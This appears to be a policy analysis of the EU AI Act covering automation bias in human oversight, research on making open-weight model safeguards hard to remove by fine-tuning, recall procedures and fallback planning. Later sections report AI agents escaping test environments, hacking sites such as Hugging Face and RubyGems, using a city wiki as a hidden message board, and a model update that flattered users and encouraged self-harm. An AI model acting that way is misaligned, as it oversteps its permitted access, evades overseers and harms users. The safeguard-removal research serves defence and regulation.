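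A notice would probably do little. Before the test, the knee researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its errors and told them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. Yet it misled them most often in those low-confidence cases. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them, although they knew it made mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

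The provision also addresses only one of the two companies that can reduce the problem. Brindle controls the screen and the instructions, while Corwen controls the workload, the choice of recruiter and how tired that recruiter is late in the day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Corwen's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers should include dealing with automation bias as far as Corwen controls its causes. This seems right, since automation bias is named in one article of the Act and it would make little sense to exclude it from the article on staffing.

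They also want courts to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, because under its first paragraph people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*. This is harder to argue from point (b) alone, which uses the word "aware", so a regulator would do better to start from the first paragraph and treat point (b) as one example of what it requires.

Even on that reading, focusing on a single bias could backfire. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to overrule the output too often. That would harm Corwen and every applicant whose correct assessment a suspicious recruiter overturns. The professionals in the hiring experiment already ignored much good advice, and a stronger warning about over-reliance would not have helped them.

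Article 14(4)(b) can ensure that overseers have heard of automation bias, and it gives authorities a reason to ask what a provider has done about it, but it cannot make overseers notice a wrong answer. It is also difficult to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is not proof of automation bias.

### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of checking human oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that Corwen's recruiter took a course and has a stop button, but Corwen could pass even if its recruiter catches no errors. The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a set period while testers record whether they find its errors. This costs more than a checklist, requires people who know how to run such studies, and may need repeating after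 a software update or a change of staff.

Some figures that are easier to collect can warn of poor oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of poor attention. A recruiter who approved 40 rejections in two minutes, for example, clearly paid too little attention. Time stamps won't reveal every failure, though, because slow decisions can also be bad.

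The override rate is more misleading. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the computer as a sign that the computer is really making the decision. The reviewer in the worked example overturns 61 of 1,000 outputs and would look independent, but nearly triples the number of errors. A regulator who set a minimum override rate would reward that reviewer and penalise a careful recruiter who agrees with a good tool.

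A regulator should instead ask what share of wrong outputs overseers catch and what share of correct outputs they overturn, because these two rates determine whether review is worthwhile. To measure these rates, Brindle could prepare 300 invented applications, 50 of them clearly misranked, and Corwen could mix them into its recruiters' ordinary work over several weeks. Checking each application for five minutes beforehand would take 25 hours in total, and Brindle could use the same method for all its customers.

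If the recruiters catch 30 of the 50 errors and overturn 12 of the 250 correct rankings, their catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points, and their overturn rate is 4.8%, plus or minus about 2.6 points. The overturn rate is then very probably above 1.2%, the point at which reviewing a tool with 2% errors stops being useful. A test of this size could not rank individual recruiters reliably, but it would show Corwen that its current arrangement is probably making things worse.

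The planted files have to be spread out. If a sixth of the files a recruiter reviews in a morning contain an obvious mistake, the recruiter will soon start looking for mistakes, and the company's oversight will look better than it is. The errors also have to be ones that everybody would recognise, such as mistaking a master's degree for a school certificate.

Many accusations of unfairness are harder to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply and a company invites four men and three women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a sensible recruiter might see nothing wrong. Authorities can look for discrimination more effectively in thousands of decisions than in one recruiter's reaction to one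 shortlist.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects that until the duties for high-risk systems start, buyers will use contracts to establish whether human oversight is real, if they do so at all. A seller could promise to pay if its oversight fails, which would be expensive for a seller with poor overseers. This might protect a company that buys a service from Brindle, but a rejected applicant is not a party to the contract.

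Green would go further and require public agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports their proposed oversight. They would have to publish this justification and get approval after a public review. Including the results of a planted-error test in a city council's fundamental rights impact assessment would also make it harder to blame one employee for a missed error. If the test showed that all the council's recruiters missed 40% of the errors under the same workload, the council would have known this when it set the workload.

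## Whether safeguards can be made hard to remove

Trained reviewers still miss many errors, so a lot depends on the safeguards inside the model, which help only if they are still in place when someone uses it. An afternoon of fine-tuning removes Alder's refusals. A legal duty to build safeguards that are harder to remove makes sense only if such safeguards exist. As of late 2026, they exist for some dangers, but mostly in small research models.

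Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes. Researchers measure it by retraining a protected model and recording how much text, or how many training steps (small adjustments of the weights), it takes to restore the unwanted ability. A good result shows only that the attacks they tried failed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A defence can still increase the amount of retraining and data needed.

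### Defences added to a finished model

Developers would prefer to add a defence after the main training, because this avoids repeating the most expensive step. One method is to repeatedly simulate tampering and adjust the model so that the tampering achieves less. This can protect a model's refusals and block its access to dangerous knowledge.

Inventors of methods for making safeguards hard to remove often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. One step can cover a batch of examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks (300 steps of 16 examples make 4,800 examples), but running several hundred steps is still very little work. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

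Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. A widely used version scrambles how a model represents a subject such as virology and is meant to leave other subjects intact. Models do badly on questions about the subject right after unlearning, but the effect is fragile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been there.

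Customers can therefore break such a safeguard by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that a related defence quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They removed text on weapons-related biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then identified harmless ones to keep. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. To check what the models had learned, they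 tested them on fairly harmless facts that tend to appear alongside the dangerous ones.

The researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the retraining more than ten times better than models with defences added afterwards, and showed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

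However, the filtered models could answer questions about the subject when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts how the model handles the subject helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model probably adds less then.

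Filtering has a more basic limit. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. By that reasoning, filtering could not protect Alder's refusal to guess an applicant's religion, because the guess takes only ordinary knowledge about names, schools and holidays, which no developer could delete. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate abilities that overlap heavily, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

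Even for knowledge, the barrier is modest. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training text, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Finding good data may be harder. The attack used a collection of 24,453 documents, which cost more than $200,000 to create along with related datasets and tests. Nobody knows how well a cheaper and rougher collection would work.

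Making safeguards hard to remove also protects people only if nobody manages to remove them. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A defence that would stop 99% of attackers may therefore protect no one if the other 1% share their modified models.

### Finer filters and active suppression

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was only about one 30th. The model scored close to chance on two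 medical exams and slightly worse than normal in biology, but its scores in other subjects did not fall.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the filtered model learned, not how hard it is to retrain. Its advantage in resisting retraining was much smaller. Bringing it up to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as much text as it did for a model treated with unlearning.

The experiment also gave evidence against the common worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it. After refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests.

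*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering, because a model can still learn some medicine from the documents that remain. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The paper compares four defences on models with about 1 billion parameters. In the table, "loss" measures how badly a model predicts the right answer to a question, relative to an unfiltered model and before any retraining. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to retrain the model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

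| Defence | Added loss in medicine (intended) | Added loss in biology (unintended) | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

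Before retraining, the model treated with unlearning showed the least medical knowledge, but retraining restored that knowledge faster than in almost any other model. A developer that tested only the model it was about to publish, without retraining it, would have picked one of the weakest defences.

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering documents alone did, with little damage outside medicine and biology. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about as much text as 17 novels, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's original training data.

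These numbers seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens in the earlier experiment, where filtering documents was enough. But the two studies used different models, filters and tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens it needed to predict medical papers well. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of such papers long before it learns the facts. A regulator therefore cannot use a token count from one study as a general standard.

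Evidence from commercial models is limited. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that deliberately retrained versions of the model still did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. If so, the release was acceptable because even the worst version was not too dangerous to release, and it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would hold in a more capable model.

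### What a developer can still do from its own servers

Controls kept on a developer's servers, such as content filters and account bans, protect against misuse that a model's training does not prevent. Bengio and colleagues call the filters very effective against accidents and misuse, although the filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

Determined users often get past these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, mentions a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use. Without the number of attempts, that count doesn't give a success rate, but Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time if they get ten tries.

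The main advantage of a closed model is that its developer can replace a faulty version after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey.

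Closed models are less well protected when customers can fine-tune them, as the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The provider can inspect a customer's training data, but Casper and colleagues consider reliably detecting disguised harmful data an open problem. Still, the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can test it before the customer gets access, keep the usual filters in place, and shut it down.

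Filtering the training data could help closed models as well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive biology out of the training data and connect the model to a database on the subject only for users it trusts. Filtering protects an open model less well because the model can still use sensitive passages that someone supplies, but that ability is useful here because the provider controls the database.

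Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so the protection that closed models offer may not last long. An ability that needs careful guarding on one company's servers could be available for download within a year, unless the open-weight developer has found a durable safeguard or decides not to publish its model.

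### What "state of the art" can require

Under recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, safeguards against forbidden sexual images must match the state of the art to be adequate. If "state of the art" means common practice, the standard is very low. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against deliberate retraining before release. If it means the best laboratory result, Alder would have to use active suppression, which nobody has shown to work in a model hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment.

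A more sensible standard is to require the best method that researchers have shown to work and that the developer can reasonably afford. For dangerous scientific knowledge, this standard currently favors filtering the training data, because filtering takes so little computing power. But Bengio and colleagues note that the field has not yet established best practices, so a developer with evidence for another method should be free to use it.

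Article 55 requires "state of the art" testing for models with systemic risk. The focus on testing matters because tests are easier to improve than defences. Casper et al. and Tse et al. both consider it necessary to test an open-weight model after deliberately tampering with it. A developer that tests only the version it intends to publish is therefore behind the state of the art, even if no good defence against tampering exists.

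Under both the image bans and Article 55, it matters whether the safeguards work, even if the best available defence is still weak. Developers who have used that defence may argue that they have met their duty, because the law cannot require something that nobody knows how to build. This is a fair argument about blame, but it does not address whether the safeguards work.

Defenders of open models fear the opposite, that regulators will demand safeguards that survive any amount of retraining. If they did, no developer could lawfully publish weights. The law does not go that far, since the image bans exempt results that require significant technical modification, and mitigating a risk does not mean eliminating it. It is unclear how long filtering would protect an image model, because the experiments described above all used text models.

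For the most capable models, meeting the duty in effect means deciding whether and how to release them. If no safeguard will last, the developer can still reduce the risk by releasing the model later, giving access to fewer people, or withholding the weights. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and the Code of Practice tends toward the same position.

Some developers of open models accept this too. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Their framework allows full release if even maliciously altered versions pose an acceptable risk, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and no release if a model crosses a red line. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.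 Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

The best objection to holding back a model is that it may achieve nothing. If a similar model is already available for download, people who want to misuse it will use that one, while researchers and small firms lose a useful tool. Regulators should therefore consider how much risk a release adds to what already exists. But every developer can argue that its model adds little to the one before, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Özcan and colleagues also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so voluntary restraint mostly benefits the least restrained companies.

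For models with systemic risk, it seems right to treat the duty as a decision about whether to release the model, as long as the developer first applies the defences that work. This would be excessive for most other models. No known defence would make Alder's refusal to guess people's religion hard to remove, but withholding a useful model for that reason would be disproportionate, because Brindle has to make its hiring tool comply anyway.

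An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. An independent team would get a large open-weight model with the best available defences, a realistic budget, and permission to combine retraining with supplied documents. Experts would judge whether the team had restored an ability that matters in practice, since multiple-choice questions cannot show this. The team would record all the money and work it used, including for data collection, and compare the total with what the same help would take to get elsewhere, for instance from an older open model or a hired specialist.

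If removing the safeguards cost at least as much as the alternatives, and the model had kept its ordinary abilities, durable safeguards would exist and the law could require them without stopping open release. If the team removed them in a weekend for a few hundred dollars, no available safeguard would be adequate for that ability, and the developer could only choose whether to publish the model.

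The result might also change as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective with size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. If large models can, a filter that works today may fail in a more capable model trained on the same documents. Until someone tests this in larger models, the burden of proof should lie with the developer that wants to publish the weights, because it can still publish them later but can't take them back once it has.

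## Whether an unsafe system can be withdrawn and what its users fall back on

When a safeguard fails in a product already in use, the AI Act makes the provider responsible for repairing or withdrawing the product, and the authorities responsible if the provider does nothing. Both need someone to still control the product, which is normally true of a hosted service but not of published weights. Users may also depend on the product so heavily that they keep using it after they learn of the fault.

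### From the first suspicion to a recall

Suppose it is March 2028 and the high-risk duties apply to Brindle's hiring tool. After an update, the tool starts marking down applicants over 50, whose age it infers from the length of their careers. A recruiter at Corwen notices that experienced applicants keep ranking near the bottom, and Corwen tells Brindle.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, Brindle must act immediately once it has reason to think that the tool breaks the rules. It must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool, whichever is appropriate, and inform its distributors and customers. A withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while a recall means getting it back from existing customers, or taking it out of service or disabling it for them. Because the tool runs on its own servers, Brindle could restore the previous version for everyone that afternoon.

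Age discrimination in hiring probably also counts as a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

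The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If Corwen noticed the problem on 6 March but didn't tell Brindle until 15 March, Brindle might have six days left. Guidance from the Commission could settle the point. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)).

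Until Brindle has informed the authorities, it also may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can meet both duties by switching the tool off, keeping an untouched copy of the faulty version and informing the authorities before it changes anything. Without this rule, a provider could quietly install an update and then say it can no longer reproduce the fault.

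The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If Brindle denies that anything is wrong, the authority can use the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*. The authority evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act, and the article sets no deadline for this evaluation. If it finds a breach, the authority gives Brindle at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. If Brindle still does nothing, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the tool in its own country.

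Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must make sure that suitable restrictions apply there too. The first country's ban applies in the meantime, so its applicants are protected during this stage, but they may not be during the earlier ones. At 1,000 applications a day, Corwen's tool could rank 15,000 people during the 15 working days alone, so protecting them depends largely on Brindle acting before anyone orders it to.

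Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but Article 20 will not apply until the other high-risk duties do. A national authority could evaluate a hiring tool today, but few of the Act's rules would apply to the tool yet.

The procedure is more useful against the banned image generators. But an authority that found a nudification site in breach on 2 December 2026, the first day of the ban, could still have given it until 23 December to comply, so the fact that most of the popular sites were online on 3 December is weak evidence about enforcement.

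### A larger role for the AI Office

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 75 so that the AI Office in Brussels alone supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems connected with policing, borders, finance and the courts. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X.

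Brindle remains under a national authority because it built its tool on another company's model. If Alder sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise Alder, while a national authority would still supervise Corwen as the deployer. In a case like the overloaded recruiter, the AI Office would then examine the tool's design and the national authority would examine the supermarket's staffing, although each needs to know about both.

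The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to give access to a system or preserve data. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. To enforce its decisions, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. It must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, and name the companies.

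A central regulator prevents companies from settling in whichever country is most lenient. The opinion piece *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) gives the example of Ireland, where pressure for heavy GDPR fines clashed with the country's wish to stay attractive to the companies it regulates. The disadvantage is that everyone depends on the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the office to step in, and may wait four months to hear whether it will. The office can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint, so an urgent case need not take that long.

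The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the source code. Under *Article 93*, it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined.

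The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would struggle to defend a recall in court without such an evaluation, because it would have to explain why milder measures were not enough.

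### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission sent questions to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

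In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it.

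In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

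*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it has not opened a formal investigation into either company, fined one or recalled a model. This is slow compared with the pace of AI development, though not for a regulator with new powers. In the meantime, the public's main protection has been the companies' control of their own servers.

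It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The lawyers' objection is serious if the Commission wants to punish the tests themselves. But a provider must also assess the risks of the models it sells. If a company saw a model escape a test environment and later released that model or a closely related one, the Commission can ask what the company wrote about the escape in its risk assessment, without needing any authority over the laboratory.

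### Checking what providers claim

The Commission's questions are useful only if it can tell whether the answers are true. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and two other organisations point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

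Article 92 provides for testing, outside experts and access to source code, so Cerqueira Da Costa's stronger claim that regulators have no tools for independent verification is wrong as a description of the law. Providers also risk fines for misleading answers. Regulators may, however, lack people and computers. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget.

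By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what its agents have already done. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a site for sharing code, in May. To find incidents like that without relying on the company, a regulator would need the company's logs.

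Open-weight models are easier to check in one respect, since the AI Office can download Alder's model, test it and count its parameters without asking Alder. But the usual estimate of training compute also depends on how much text Alder trained the model on, which the Office could not see. It would still have to rely on Alder to say whether the model is above the threshold for systemic risk.

Some breaches can be found without testing a model. For example, a small office could check from a list whether models disclose basic information about their training data. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that only 12% of Chinese open-source models do, although 88% are accessible in the EU.

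National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. They were set up late, which helped to delay the high-risk duties, and their readiness is hard to judge. In November 2026, member states were sharing their first experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate. Cerqueira Da Costa expects the authorities' capacity to vary considerably. If it does, Brindle's applicants may depend on whichever country investigates first, because Article 79 lets authorities in other countries build on its work.

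### Copies that nobody can recall

Because Alder has published its weights, it could meet the terms of a recall by deleting its download page and asking other sites to do the same, but copies already saved would keep running.

A recall of open weights also mostly affects the wrong people. A hospital that hears about the recall will probably stop using the model, or at least ask its lawyers, but someone who downloaded it to make forbidden images will ignore the recall. The hospital might not have to stop, because Article 93 is addressed to the model's provider. To make the hospital stop, a national authority would have to show that the hospital's own system breaks the Act.

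Authorities can also turn to the businesses that sell or use the tool. Brindle sells a product under its own name, so an authority can order it to replace the model or take the tool off the market. Corwen is an "operator" under the Act, like any deployer, and an authority can order it to stop using the tool. These orders matter because businesses reach far more people with AI than hobbyists do and are easier for authorities to find.

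An app store that offers an AI app in the EU may count as a distributor, which would make it an operator too. EU market surveillance law also lets authorities have content removed from a website, or access to the site restricted, if nothing else would end a serious risk. Sites that host only a model's weights are a harder case, because Article 79 covers AI systems and a file of weights may be only a model. Article 93 covers providers, and a hosting site did not develop the model. An authority might have to rely on the host's goodwill or on the Digital Services Act, under which a site that knowingly keeps illegal content can lose its protection from liability.

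Removing a model from the large hosting sites is still useful, partly because a business would have to explain to its customers why it uses a model that Hugging Face has taken down. But removal does least to stop determined people, who are the main worry with the most dangerous models.

The rules are also hard to enforce against developers outside the EU. Cerqueira Da Costa compares these developers with Clearview AI, a face recognition company that refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators or to delete Europeans' data. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe also has little to lose there. Cerqueira Da Costa puts the developers of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in this group. This is too pessimistic for Qwen at least, because its developer, Alibaba, also runs the shopping site AliExpress in Europe, and a fine could hurt that business.

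### When European users lost access

In June 2026, European companies suddenly lost access to two AI models because of a US order unrelated to the AI Act. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. According to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

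Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) describes the loss as a "wake-up call" for Europe. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). An American firm with a Berlin office might therefore have the same problem as a German one.

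European customers lost access to the models through no fault of their own and had no way to restore it. A recall under Article 93 would affect them in much the same way, except that the Commission would normally talk to the provider first and customers might hear about it. A company running open-weight models on its own machines would have been unaffected in June. Because a government can use a provider's ability to shut down unsafe models to withdraw safe ones too, anyone who wants protection against both risks has to plan for them.

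### Who has to have a plan

Article 15(4) of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a fallback plan. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and adds that technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duty falls on the provider, and the word "may" means that backup plans are one option among several. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article more generally.

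For Brindle, redundancy could mean a second server that takes over when the first one fails. The second server would run the same tool, so it would not help if an authority withdrew the tool for discriminating against older applicants, or if Alder's model had to be withdrawn. A fail-safe plan would keep applications waiting for a person instead of being rejected, but Corwen would still have to find someone to review them.

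The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has put a much clearer duty on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a firm relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function, it must have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails or the service deteriorates. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move to them, and document and test its plans. A bank that uses an outside company's AI to decide on loans will usually need such a plan, but it probably won't need one for a chatbot that suggests marketing slogans.

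The AI Act places no similar duty on deployers in general. Cybersecurity law requires hospitals, energy companies and some others to plan for business continuity, mainly in case of security incidents. Article 26 will oblige Corwen to suspend its hiring tool if the tool may present a risk, but no article requires it to plan beforehand how it will hire without the tool.

That gap also weakens oversight. If Corwen loses the tool and its one recruiter spends five minutes on each application, the recruiter will get through 96 a day while 1,000 arrive. After ten working days, 9,040 people will be waiting. A manager who knows this has a strong reason to decide that the recruiter's suspicions about how the tool treats older applicants need more study, instead of letting the recruiter stop the tool, even though the stop button works.

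Authorities face the same pressure, sometimes for good reasons. In the knee study, clinicians made far fewer errors with the AI than without it. Withdrawing a tool like that over a fault that affected a few patients could harm more people than it protected. The regulator might do better to restrict the tool, for example by barring it for the type of scan it misreads. But if a hospital has no other way to read those scans, the regulator may feel unable to do even that.

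### Staff who can take over

Those clinicians had read every scan both with and without the AI, so they were used to reading scans unaided. After five years of relying on a tool, a department might do worse without it than it did before adopting it. Corwen's recruiters could still read a CV, but new ones might never have had to choose 50 people out of 1,000 themselves, and the colleagues who used to do it may have left.

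Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives an economic reason why companies fail to keep people who could take over from their AI. Customers cannot see whether a supplier still has such people, and will not pay for an ability that nobody can demonstrate. A supplier's promise to pay if those people fail helps only if courts enforce it, and they may reduce the payment to the customer's actual loss. Bauer thinks courts should enforce more of the promised payment if they accept that preserving human skills is a legitimate interest, but knows of no court that has done so.

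In Bauer's model, insurers can make matters worse by refusing to cover AI for long enough. Suppliers can then no longer afford large promises, courts stop seeing any reason to enforce them, and the promises do not return when the insurance does. This theoretical result rests on assumed numbers and does not show how fast real recruiters or radiologists lose their skills. The first step of the argument fits Corwen well enough, though, since no applicant or customer would pay it to keep up the skills of ten extra recruiters.

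A cheaper method would be to switch the tool off for one day a month. Corwen would see how large the backlog gets, the recruiters would get some practice, and Corwen could later compare their choices with the tool's rankings. Authorities could ask for the results when they check whether oversight is effective, even though the Act does not mention such a test.

### A second supplier

Companies can also prepare a replacement for the model. Cornelißen advises developers to build their software so that they can change models in the settings, and to rehearse switching to a second provider or to a model on their own machines. A firm that had switched from Anthropic to another American company would still have had a working model in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models, but a wider order could have stopped both companies' models.

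If the system is high-risk, Brindle may well need a new conformity assessment when it replaces Alder's model in an emergency, even if it has made the technical preparations. Brindle can avoid this by naming the second model in its original documentation and testing the tool with it in advance. That roughly doubles the testing, and Brindle has to repeat it whenever either model changes.

A downloaded model is the most secure fallback against foreign governments and suppliers, because no one can switch it off. But the firm using it must supply its own filters and monitoring. If Brindle keeps an open-weight model in reserve and adds those safeguards only on the day it needs the model, Corwen could end up replacing a withdrawn tool with a less safe one.
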